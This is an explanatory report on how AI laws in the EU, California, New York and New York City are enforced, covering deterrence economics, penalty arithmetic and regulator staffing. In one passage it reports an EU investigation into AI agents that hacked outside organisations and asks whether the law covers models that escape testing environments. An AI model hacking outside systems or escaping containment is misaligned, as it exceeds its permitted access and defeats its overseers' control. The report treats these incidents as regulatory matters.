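# Enforcement capacity and priorities: what decides whether AI rules work

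## What has to happen before an AI rule binds anyone

Enforcement means finding, proving and penalising violations of a law. For laws on artificial intelligence, most enforcement has only just begun. California's statute on the most advanced AI models took effect in January 2026, and the European Union could not fine the developers of such models before August 2026. A New York City law on hiring software and the United States' export controls on AI chips are a few years older and have longer enforcement records.

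One view is that who enforces an AI law matters more than how it is worded. In its strongest form, this view holds that the same law could lead companies to change how they test and release their models under one enforcer, but only to publish the required document under another.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act come close to setting up the experiment. Both put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Both require developers to publish a safety framework, a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, and penalise those that depart from their own plan. The penalty clauses, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, list the same breaches in almost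 the same words.

New York and California will administer their frontier AI laws differently. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, New York will run its act through a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already handles reports of cyber incidents. Large developers must register with that office and pay towards its costs, and the office can write further rules. California's legislature gave its administering agency no similar power to write rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's early choices in carrying out its law, such as which companies to cover and how much detail to require in a framework, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

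Comparing the two laws is an imperfect experiment. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no results yet. The texts also differ slightly. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, and only California's statute has whistleblower protections specific to these developers. If companies behave differently in the two states in 2028, researchers will have to work out how much of the difference comes from the shorter deadline and how much from the agency.

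Comparing a single set of rules at two different times is cleaner. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount that the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make the AI developer Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. In their account, the government changed its position but not the rules. One episode with one company is weak support for a general claim, but it shows that an enforcer can start and stop a rule's effect.

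### The main rules and who enforces them

The EU's AI Act has two kinds of enforcer. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do a wide range of tasks. National market surveillance authorities check most other AI systems. Many countries were slow to set theirs up. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the Commission's list had eight out of 27 (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament research service briefing). Amendments in 2026 then moved some of this work to the AI Office, which now has sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model when one corporate group makes both (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

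New York State also divides enforcement. The new office will administer the RAISE Act and, the law firm Davis Polk notes, enforce certain provisions itself, while the attorney general sues for civil penalties.

Maximum fines vary widely. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for engaging in a prohibited AI practice. A New York City employer that uses an unaudited hiring tool risks a fine of $500 to $1,500, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, though each day of use can count as a separate violation. Unlike violations of the AI statutes, export offences can also carry up to 20 years in prison, according to *Penalties*, a page by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

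The 2026 amendments postponed the start of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Enforcer | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Office | Document models; for the most advanced, assess and reduce systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
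| EU AI Act, other AI systems | Mainly national market surveillance authorities | Avoid prohibited practices; disclose AI use; meet high-risk requirements | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (prohibited practices) | In stages, 2 February 2025 to 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
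| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | As in California, plus registration | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Have hiring tools audited for bias and publish information about the audit | $1,500 per violation; each day can count separately | Enforceable since 5 July 2023 |
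| US chip export controls | Commerce Department | Obtain a licence before exporting advanced AI chips to restricted destinations | Administrative: $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Criminal: 20 years in prison and $1 million | October 2022, with many later changes |

A company deciding whether to comply has less reason to care about these maximum penalties than about the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. That probability depends on a chain of events.

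### From a statute to a changed decision

The duty has to apply to the company. Somebody has to check whether the company is complying and notice the violation. The agency has to prove the violation and decide to act on it. Then the company has to receive a penalty and pay it, and other firms have to hear about the penalty.

Whether a duty applies depends partly on its start date and its scope. Providers of new general-purpose models came under the AI Act on 2 August 2025, but they had a one-year grace period in which the duties applied and the AI Office could not yet penalise breaches, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. In autumn 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act's scope includes models that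 escape from a testing environment.

Whether a regulator investigates a possible violation can depend on chance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's statute has no systematic way to verify compliance, so cases will have to start from media reports, whistleblower tips or the attorney general's suspicions. One later inquiry fits that description. In late September 2026, the state's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that had already made the news, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department also said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more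 broadly. The AI Office has tried to widen its sources with a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, all listed in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

An agency can miss violations even when it checks for them. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year (Mayuga (2025), in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce*). The city's consumer agency reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and flagged one problem. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical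 audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)).

An agency must do more to prove a breach than to notice one. Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission must find that a provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. To gather evidence, the Commission can send a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to fine. The Commission can fine a provider just for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly, which avoids some of the difficulty of proving the underlying breach.

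An agency that can prove a violation can still choose not to act. The Commission "may" impose fines under Article 101, and New York's attorney general "may" sue. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when those dialogues are not enough.

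One American export enforcement case ended in a large penalty. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for unlawful exports to China, the second-highest penalty the Bureau of Industry and Security has ever imposed, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 enforcement agenda takes shape* (2026). (The goods were machines for making semiconductors, not AI chips.) Two weeks later an export enforcement official cited the settlement as a warning to other firms, telling them to "follow the law or be prepared for the consequences", as Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reported. He wanted general deterrence, the effect of one firm's inspection or penalty on the behaviour of others, but the speech shows only that he gave the warning. The European Commission gave its warning before any recall. In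 September 2026 a Commission spokesman told reporters that the AI Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

Failures at successive enforcement steps compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a company breaks a rule and each of the five steps, from someone looking to the company paying, has an 80% chance of success. About a third of violations then end in a paid penalty (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the chance that anyone looks falls to 10% and the other steps stay the same, the share drops to about 4%, whatever the maximum fine.

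An agency's enforcement capacity is the staff, money, expertise and legal powers it has for finding and penalising violations. Its enforcement priorities are the rules and firms it chooses to focus that capacity on. Enforcement discretion is its legal freedom not to pursue a violation it knows of. These distinctions matter when repairing a weak law, because more staff would help an agency that fails to notice violations but not one that has decided not to pursue them.

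If enforcement fails often enough, the result can be de facto legalization, where a ban or duty remains law but breaking it carries so little risk that firms treat the conduct as allowed. Local Law 144 may be an example. The comptroller's audit showed that the city missed problems, but supporting a claim of de facto legalization would also take evidence that employers knew how weak the checks were and skipped the audits the law requires for that reason.

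### What "no cases so far" can mean

There are at least four possible explanations when a law has produced no penalties after a year or two: firms are complying, nobody has checked, the law does not cover the conduct, or the agency knew of violations and chose not to act. Other evidence is needed to tell which explanation is right.

Compliance is the most testable explanation. If firms are complying, someone outside the agency who re-examines a sample of them, preferably a random one, should find few breaches. The comptroller's staff did roughly this in New York City and found 17 potential problems, which weighs against the idea that employers were simply complying. This evidence is limited because a potential problem is not a proven violation, and a review of posted audits can't reveal anything about employers who posted none.

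If nobody looked for violations, the agency's records should show few inspections, document requests and complaints, and little follow-up. But few complaints don't necessarily mean that companies are complying, because complaints may not reach the agency. New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When test callers rang the city's 311 complaint line 12 times about the law, staff routed only three of the calls correctly.

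The first step in finding out whether a law covered a company's conduct is to compare the law's dates and definitions with what the company did. The lack of fines on general-purpose model providers between August 2025 and August 2026 is not evidence of how they behaved, because regulators could not yet fine them. Disputes over scope are harder to settle and may stay open until a court rules. If an agency establishes the facts and then closes the case for lack of jurisdiction, that suggests the law did not reach the conduct.

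A decision not to act is the hardest explanation to confirm from outside, since it requires evidence of what the agency knew, such as internal memos, staff testimony or a published policy of leniency. Europe's compliance dialogues add to the difficulty because they may leave no public case behind, whether the provider repairs its risk assessment or officials let the matter drop. To tell which happened, outsiders would have to learn what the AI Office asked for and what the provider then changed.

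A new law may also have produced no fines because cases are still in progress. The steps that Article 101 requires take time, so even an energetic regulator that sent its first questions in late August 2026 might well have fined nobody by December.

### Other reasons a rule might work or fail

What a rule does depends on its wording as well as its enforcement. New York's original RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required an independent audit every year and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. According to Cooley, the amendments of March 2026 removed the prohibition and the audit and cut the top fine to $3 million. The new office can add some reporting requirements through its rulemaking power, but however strict it is, it cannot penalise a deployment that the statute no longer forbids. The enforcer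 can therefore matter more than the text only for duties that the text contains.

Market pressure could lead companies to comply with a rule even where it is hardly enforced. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that many developers of frontier models are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. A poorly enforced law in one state could then look effective when the compliance was actually due to a neighbouring state's agency or a large customer.

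The effect of reputation is hard to separate from that of enforcement, because companies can see enforcement coming. During the year when the AI Office could not fine anyone, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models signed its code of practice and discussed their risk assessments with its staff. They may have wanted to look responsible, or they may have been preparing for 2 August 2026, when fines become possible. The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems gives a way to test this. Companies that slow their preparations when the deadline moves were probably responding to the prospect of enforcement, while those that continue have some other motive.

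Developers also face civil liability, the risk that a private party sues. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues note in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause, but that a developer's published framework may still fall under California's false advertising law. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. New York's act expressly creates no private right of action, which would let affected people sue under the act without waiting for an agency. A developer that keeps to its framework for fear of private lawsuits is therefore responding to other laws, some much older than either statute.

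## When breaking a rule costs less than following it

Economists usually analyse compliance with a model of deterrence that Gary Becker of the University of Chicago published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the original article, assumed that people choose to break the law in the same way that they make other choices. They do it when they expect to gain more than they could by using their time and money elsewhere. If an offence brings in Y, and the offender has a probability p of receiving a punishment worth f, the expected utility of the offence is:

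EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

U is the value the offender puts on a given income. Raising either the chance of being fined (p) or the size of the fine (f) makes the offence less attractive. For someone neutral about risk, a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain $100 fine. A risk-averse person fears the rare large fine more than the certain small one, and a person who likes risk fears it less.

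Becker concluded from this that if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously, because catching offenders costs money while raising a fine costs almost nothing. A statute that combines a huge maximum fine with a tiny enforcement budget takes this approach, whether or not its drafters intended it. Becker also saw a possible flaw, since judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high.

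*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of the economics of pollution enforcement, explains that a company complies if compliance costs no more than the probability of inspection multiplied by the fine. Because costs differ between companies, some may still comply when enforcement is weak, so some compliance doesn't prove that enforcement works. If the expected penalty is $500, a company that can comply for $400 does so, but one that would have to spend $2,000 does not.

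### Splitting up the probability

Becker's single probability combines several steps of the enforcement chain. Heyes (1994) separated noticing a violation from gathering enough evidence to penalise it. For a regulator, a more useful formula is:

expected penalty = e × n × s × F ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here e is the chance that the agency examines the company in a given year, n is the chance that the examiner notices the violation, and s is the chance that the agency then proves the violation and pursues it to a penalty. F is the fine. The last term accounts for delay, where t is the number of years until payment and r is the company's discount rate, the yearly return it could earn on the money. At a discount rate of 10%, a fine of €100 due in five years is equivalent to a fine of €62 today.

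Staff numbers limit e. Suppose an agency has ten investigators who can each finish six cases a year. If the law covers 3,000 companies, the agency can examine 2% of them a year, or each company once every 50 years on average. If the law covers 20 companies, the same staff could examine each one three times a year. This is a reason to expect laws on the few developers of frontier models to be easier to police than laws on everyone who uses hiring software, although a case against a frontier developer is likely to take far longer.

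Investigators can also trade e against n by doing fewer examinations and spending more time on each. Heyes's survey gives a reason to do this. Companies can spend money on being hard to inspect, for example by setting up clean dummy areas in a plant where an inspector is likely to look. In Heyes's model, they spend more on this when inspections are more frequent and less when inspections are more thorough. An AI company could similarly make itself hard to inspect by keeping few records of its tests.

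### A New York employer and the price of an audit

Local Law 144 makes the employer, not the vendor of the hiring tool, responsible for the yearly bias audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

The price of an audit is an assumption here, because the available figures come from firms that sell audits. Langley (2026), in *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, advertises $1,950 for a single tool and puts complex audits by large firms in the low-to-mid five figures. Another vendor, SOMA, charges $9,000. The calculation below uses $1,950 and $9,000 and ignores the employer's staff time.

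Under New York City's *§ 20-872 Penalties*, a first violation costs up to $500, as does any other violation on the same day. Each subsequent violation costs between $500 and $1,500, the range usually quoted. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation and that the total has no cap.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *§ 6-81 Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* sets standard penalties of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 from the third onwards. But the higher amounts appear to apply only to an employer that has already pleaded guilty, lost a case or settled within the previous two years. On that reading, an employer caught for the first time after months of use would owe $375 for each day. The statute's wording would allow up to $1,500 for each day after the first.

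The table shows how high the probability of paying a penalty must be for the audit to be the cheaper option. It leaves out the separate penalties for failing to notify candidates.

| How the city counts a year's violations | Total penalty | Break-even probability, $1,950 audit | Break-even probability, $9,000 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation at $375 | $375 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 20 days of use at $375 | $7,500 | 26% | Never pays |
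| 250 days of use at $375 | $93,750 | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| 250 days of use, $500 for the first and $1,500 for each other day | $374,000 | 0.5% | 2.4% |

How the city counts violations matters much more here than the fine for each one. An employer that is certain to be caught still saves money by skipping the audit if the city charges a single violation. But if the city charges every day at the top rate, a chance of about one in 190 of being caught is enough to make the cheaper audit worth buying.

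The real chance may be lower than that. Suppose that 2,000 employers use such tools, and that the city examines 20 of them a year and pursues half of the violations it notices. These three numbers are invented. The chance of noticing a violation can be estimated at 1 in 17, because the city's agency flagged one problem in audits where the State Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The chance of paying a penalty is then 1% × 5.9% × 50%, or about 0.03%. Even with a $374,000 penalty, the expected penalty is about $110, far less than the price of any audit.

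If the examiners noticed every violation and nothing else changed, the expected penalty would rise to $1,870, just below the cost of the cheaper audit. Doubling the maximum fine instead would raise the expected penalty to about $220.

An employer has to guess these probabilities. In January 2026, DLA Piper told employers that they might see more frequent investigations and higher civil penalties, and encouraged them to inventory their hiring tools. Advice like this can raise an employer's estimate of the expected penalty before the city opens more cases.

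### A model provider with €20 billion in turnover

The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or up to €600 million for a provider with €20 billion in turnover.

There is no public estimate of the full cost of complying, so the next table assumes three amounts. The lowest, €6 million, might pay for documentation and a small compliance team. The middle amount, €30 million, adds extensive outside testing, and the highest, €120 million, includes income lost by delaying a release. Each entry again shows how likely the company must be to pay a penalty before complying becomes cheaper.

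| Fine the provider expects if it loses | Value today | Compliance costs €6 million | Compliance costs €30 million | Compliance costs €120 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, paid at once | €600 million | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Maximum, paid after five years (10% discount rate) | €373 million | 1.6% | 8% | 32% |
| A tenth of the maximum, paid after five years | €37 million | 16% | 81% | Never pays |

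Unlike the employer, a provider could face almost certain examination, because the AI Office supervises few companies with models this large and already holds compliance dialogues with providers. The uncertainties are whether the Office can prove a breach, how close to the maximum it would set the fine, and how long the provider could delay paying.

A high maximum fine deters little if any factor in the probability of paying it is close to zero. At a 0.1% chance of paying, the €600 million fine has an expected value of €600,000. Raising the ceiling to 7% of turnover, the AI Act's limit for prohibited practices, increases the expected value to €1.4 million. At the same probability, the fine would have to be €30 billion, one and a half times the provider's annual turnover, to make €30 million of compliance spending worthwhile.

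Fines of that size have other limits. A company can't pay more than it owns, and Heyes's survey cites evidence that large American corporations moved risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which limits what a court can collect. The AI Act's percentage applies to the provider's worldwide turnover, so how well this tactic would work depends on which company counts as the provider. There is also a political limit. The economist Winston Harrington, whom Heyes quotes, warned in 1988 that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair".

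Raising the fine can also lower the probability of collecting it. A company facing a larger fine has more reason to spend money on lawyers, which reduces s. In some of the models Heyes reviews, this effect is strong enough that a higher fine leads to more illegal pollution. Harsh penalties can also discourage companies from reporting their own violations, so fewer problems get fixed. California's SB 53 relies on developers to report critical safety incidents, and they could report fewer if they expect a report to start an expensive case against them.

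The formula understates the threat to a model provider in one respect, because F can include more than a fine. In serious cases the AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Wilson Sonsini explains. If a quarter of the provider's €20 billion annual revenue comes from the EU, and all of that depends on one model, a three-month withdrawal would cost €1.25 billion in revenue. That is about twice the maximum fine, and the loss would start immediately.

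### What happened when agencies inspected more

The effect of inspections is difficult to measure because agencies rarely choose inspection sites at random. They tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident, and accident rates usually fall after a bad year anyway. Between 1996 and 2006, however, California's workplace safety agency picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible ones that the agency had not chosen.

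Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to a congressional subcommittee. The researchers used data from the workers' compensation system instead of the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can look like a rise in injuries. The declines appeared to last at least five years. The researchers found no significant effect on the firms' sales, employment or survival.

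This is good evidence that inspections can change what firms do, but it only partly supports Becker's model. Levine estimated that an inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, a range that relies on an insurer's estimate of indirect costs. If that is roughly right, many firms had been passing up safety measures that would have paid for themselves, which a company that minimised its costs would not do. Levine mentions that inspections may have worked partly by providing information or making managers more aware of hazards. The study also couldn't measure general deterrence, since the comparison firms faced the same threat of inspection.

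*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The plants only slightly increased their compliance with pollution limits.

The likely reason is that the regulator was already visiting the plants that most needed a visit. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose. Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a model of how the regulator picked its targets. In that model, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants officials expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Simulations with this model suggested that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three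 times as much as the same number of random ones. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

The two results are compatible. California's agency drew its random sample from industries it already knew to be dangerous, and the study compared inspected firms with uninspected ones. In Gujarat, the extra visits were added to a system that already focused on the worst plants. An average inspection rate, such as the 2% in the example of the ten investigators, is therefore a poor guide to a particular company's risk of inspection. An agency with good leads can make that risk high for likely violators while leaving it near zero for everyone else. Most AI regulators are too new to have such leads, so they benefit less from each additional investigator.

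### Why companies comply when the expected penalty is tiny

The main objection to this arithmetic is that many companies obey rules even when breaking them would be cheaper. Harrington described the puzzle in 1988, and economists now call it the Harrington paradox. American environmental regulators seldom punished the violations they knew about, and the fines were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied most of the time. In Connecticut, according to figures Heyes reproduces, the state issued about 800 notices of violation in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, which comes to less than $6 when spread across all known violations.

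Some of the paradox may come from the way agencies measure compliance. Officials usually count a company as compliant unless they have shown that it isn't. Heyes cites a 1979 report by the US General Accounting Office, the federal government's auditor, which estimated that only 3% of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. An early White House study found that 65% of industrial sources violated their limits at some point, but that they were in violation only 11% of the time, so whether firms seem mostly compliant depends on which figure one uses. The Connecticut average could also be misleading. If the state saved its penalties for the most serious violations, the expected penalty for those was much higher than $6.

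Harrington's own explanation was that regulators treat companies differently according to their record. Suppose compliance costs a company 15 a year and the largest possible fine is 10. If the regulator fined every violation, companies would still not comply, because the fine is cheaper than compliance. Now suppose the regulator inspects every company each year but sorts them into two groups. In the lenient group, a violation brings no fine, only a move to the strict group. In the strict group, a violation costs 10, and a company that complies returns to the lenient group. A company that always violates ends up paying 10 every year. A company that complies only while it is in the strict group pays 15 one year and nothing the next, an average of 7.5. As long as it cares enough about next year's costs, it will comply every second year, and the regulator will never collect a fine.

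A regulator can use the same leverage across different sites or rules. With the same numbers, a company with two plants would rather pay 20 in fines than 30 to clean up both. If the regulator offers to overlook one plant in exchange for compliance at the other, the company accepts because it pays only 15. An outsider who saw only the overlooked plant would conclude that the regulator had given up. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, proposed such deals as another explanation of why regulators tolerate so many violations they know about.

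It is unclear how well these models describe real companies. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the two-group system in a laboratory, where participants moved between groups with different inspection rates and fines. Their compliance responded less sharply than the model predicts. The leverage also works only if a firm deals with the regulator repeatedly. A large AI developer that deals with the same office at every model release meets that condition, but a New York employer that expects an examiner once in several decades has very little to lose by getting onto a list of bad performers.

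Another explanation is reputation, both the regulator's and the company's. A fine can change what other firms believe about an agency. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied how fining an American water polluter affects both the fined plant and, through the regulator's reputation, other plants. A company may also worry about its own reputation, for instance because its customers or employees would not tolerate lawbreaking.

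Researchers outside economics have interviewed companies about their decisions and put more weight on social norms and a corporate culture that favours compliance (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005). Some of this probably depends on individuals. An engineer or compliance officer may follow a rule because that is what a competent professional does, without estimating the chance of a fine. Studies of reporting similarly find that some firms would report honestly even with no enforcement. Heyes also cites work suggesting that coercion can crowd out this motivation, so that people do less voluntarily once an authority begins to force them.

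Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue in *Profitable Misconduct* that managers' compensation contracts often undermine enforcement, whether authorities target the company or the managers themselves. A safety team's professional standards may have little effect if the executive who decides on a release earns a bonus for shipping it on time.

Norms and reputation seem most likely to secure compliance where it is cheap or visible. An audit for $1,950 is a small expense for a large employer, and many will buy one because their lawyers tell them to. Professional habit alone probably won't persuade a company to delay a major model at a cost of €120 million.

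### Persuasion backed by the threat of escalation

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite tried to combine deterrence with these other motives in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They pictured an agency's options as a pyramid. Persuasion, which the agency uses most often, is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and, at the top, the suspension or loss of a licence. The agency starts with persuasion, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and moves back down when the company cooperates.

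Starting with mild measures saves staff time and avoids antagonising companies that would have complied anyway. But the approach depends on companies believing that the agency can and will take harsher ones. A company that sees no risk of escalation can keep talking to the agency indefinitely without complying. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore thought that regulators with very severe sanctions available could achieve more by persuasion and would seldom have to use those sanctions.

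The AI Office's approach looks much like this. Compliance dialogues are at the base, and above them are demands for documents, access to a model for testing, orders to correct problems, fines and withdrawals. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office has said the dialogues will continue alongside its formal powers and may intensify. A provider that stalls in a dialogue today risks facing those powers, which the Office did not yet have in July 2026.

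Authorities often reduce penalties for companies that report their own misconduct or set up compliance programmes. Admati and colleagues show that where deterrence is weak, these discounts can increase social harm because they make misconduct more profitable. A discount lowers F in the formula, so it helps only if the resulting cooperation raises the chance of detecting and proving violations enough to offset this, or leads the company to repair the problem sooner.

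New York City's penalties also rise in steps, from $375 to $1,350 to $1,500. If the higher amounts do require an earlier guilty plea, finding or settlement within two years, the city can't impose them on an employer until it has won or settled a first case against that employer.

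## Staff, money and expertise at the agencies

To bring a first case, an agency needs investigators, lawyers and people who understand the technology. The EU's AI Office and New York's new AI office were both still hiring them in the second half of 2026.

### The AI Office in Brussels

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to figures a Commission official gave Soares (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The teams that matter most for enforcement are regulation and compliance, with 34 people, and AI safety, with 38. Most of the other 73 people do other work, such as supporting AI research and encouraging European industry to use AI.

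Other reports give numbers between 35 and 40, which can make the Office look much smaller than it is. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts only the unit that evaluates models, probably the AI safety team, which the Commission put at 38 two days later. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement. That roughly matches the size of either team alone, so it seems to leave out about half of the people who could work on a case. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts both teams and gets 71, one fewer than the official's figures.

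In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Either a few people left before the July count or the two counts treated some temporary staff differently. Politis also mentions about 40 positions, but these are separate contract jobs that the Commission expects to open in the two teams during 2027. They appear to be the 38 additional posts that the Commission proposed for its new enforcement tasks. Under an earlier plan, in November 2025, the Office wanted 53 more people, partly to run a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised programme for testing new AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*).

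The 38 posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget, which the European Parliament adopted in late November 2026 by 406 votes to 184, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). The European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026) highlights increases in a budget of €199.7 billion, including for research, humanitarian aid and border management. These headline figures don't show whether the AI Office got the posts, because a few dozen jobs in one department are too few to appear at that scale. National governments had also pressed for restraint. Their negotiating position, the Council of the EU's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026), refers to an expectation of "stable staffing levels" in the EU institutions. The Commission could still enlarge the AI Office under such a policy, but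 it might have to take the posts from other departments.

The think tank Pour Demain has called for a much larger increase. It found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* suggested that even 160 staff for the whole Office might be too few. A year later, the Office was still 15 people short of that number.

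If the Commission fills all 38 new posts, the two enforcement teams will have 110 people. They would need at least 50 more by 2030 to reach Pour Demain's target, and probably more than that, because some of the compliance team's work concerns other parts of the AI Act.

That other work is growing, because the 2026 amendments made the Office responsible for some systems that national authorities would otherwise have supervised. These systems include AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and some of the most widely used chatbots, which companies such as OpenAI and Google build on their own models. The 38 posts would increase the two teams by about half. If their workload grows by more than that, the Office will have less time for each company in 2027 than it had in 2026.

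### National authorities

EU governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities and their notifying authorities, which approve the organisations that certify some high-risk systems. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of public documents, found that a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 countries had announced no authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. For the other 14, it found at least an outline of who would do what, though two of these outlines had no official backing. Bulgaria's came from a minor party in parliament, and Germany's dated from before an election.

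By 17 June 2026, nine countries had designated both kinds of authority, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Another 12 had taken partial steps, such as naming one authority or drafting a law. Six had designated none: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

The 2025 survey attributed the delays to disputes over which body would get which powers (as in France), slow legislatures (as in Luxembourg) and national politics (as in Germany). More than ten months after the deadline, the tracker still listed all three in the partial group. Germany's cabinet had adopted a draft law in February 2026, but both chambers of parliament still had to pass it.

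Estimates of how many bodies will share the work range from dozens to thousands. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) listed 72 bodies across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway in September 2026, including 41 market surveillance authorities. It names bodies in Austria and Belgium, where the June tracker showed no appointments. Those governments may have acted over the summer. But the paper describes the Netherlands as having one main authority, while the Dutch draft law of April 2026 divides the work among ten, so the list may mix expected appointments with ones already made in law.

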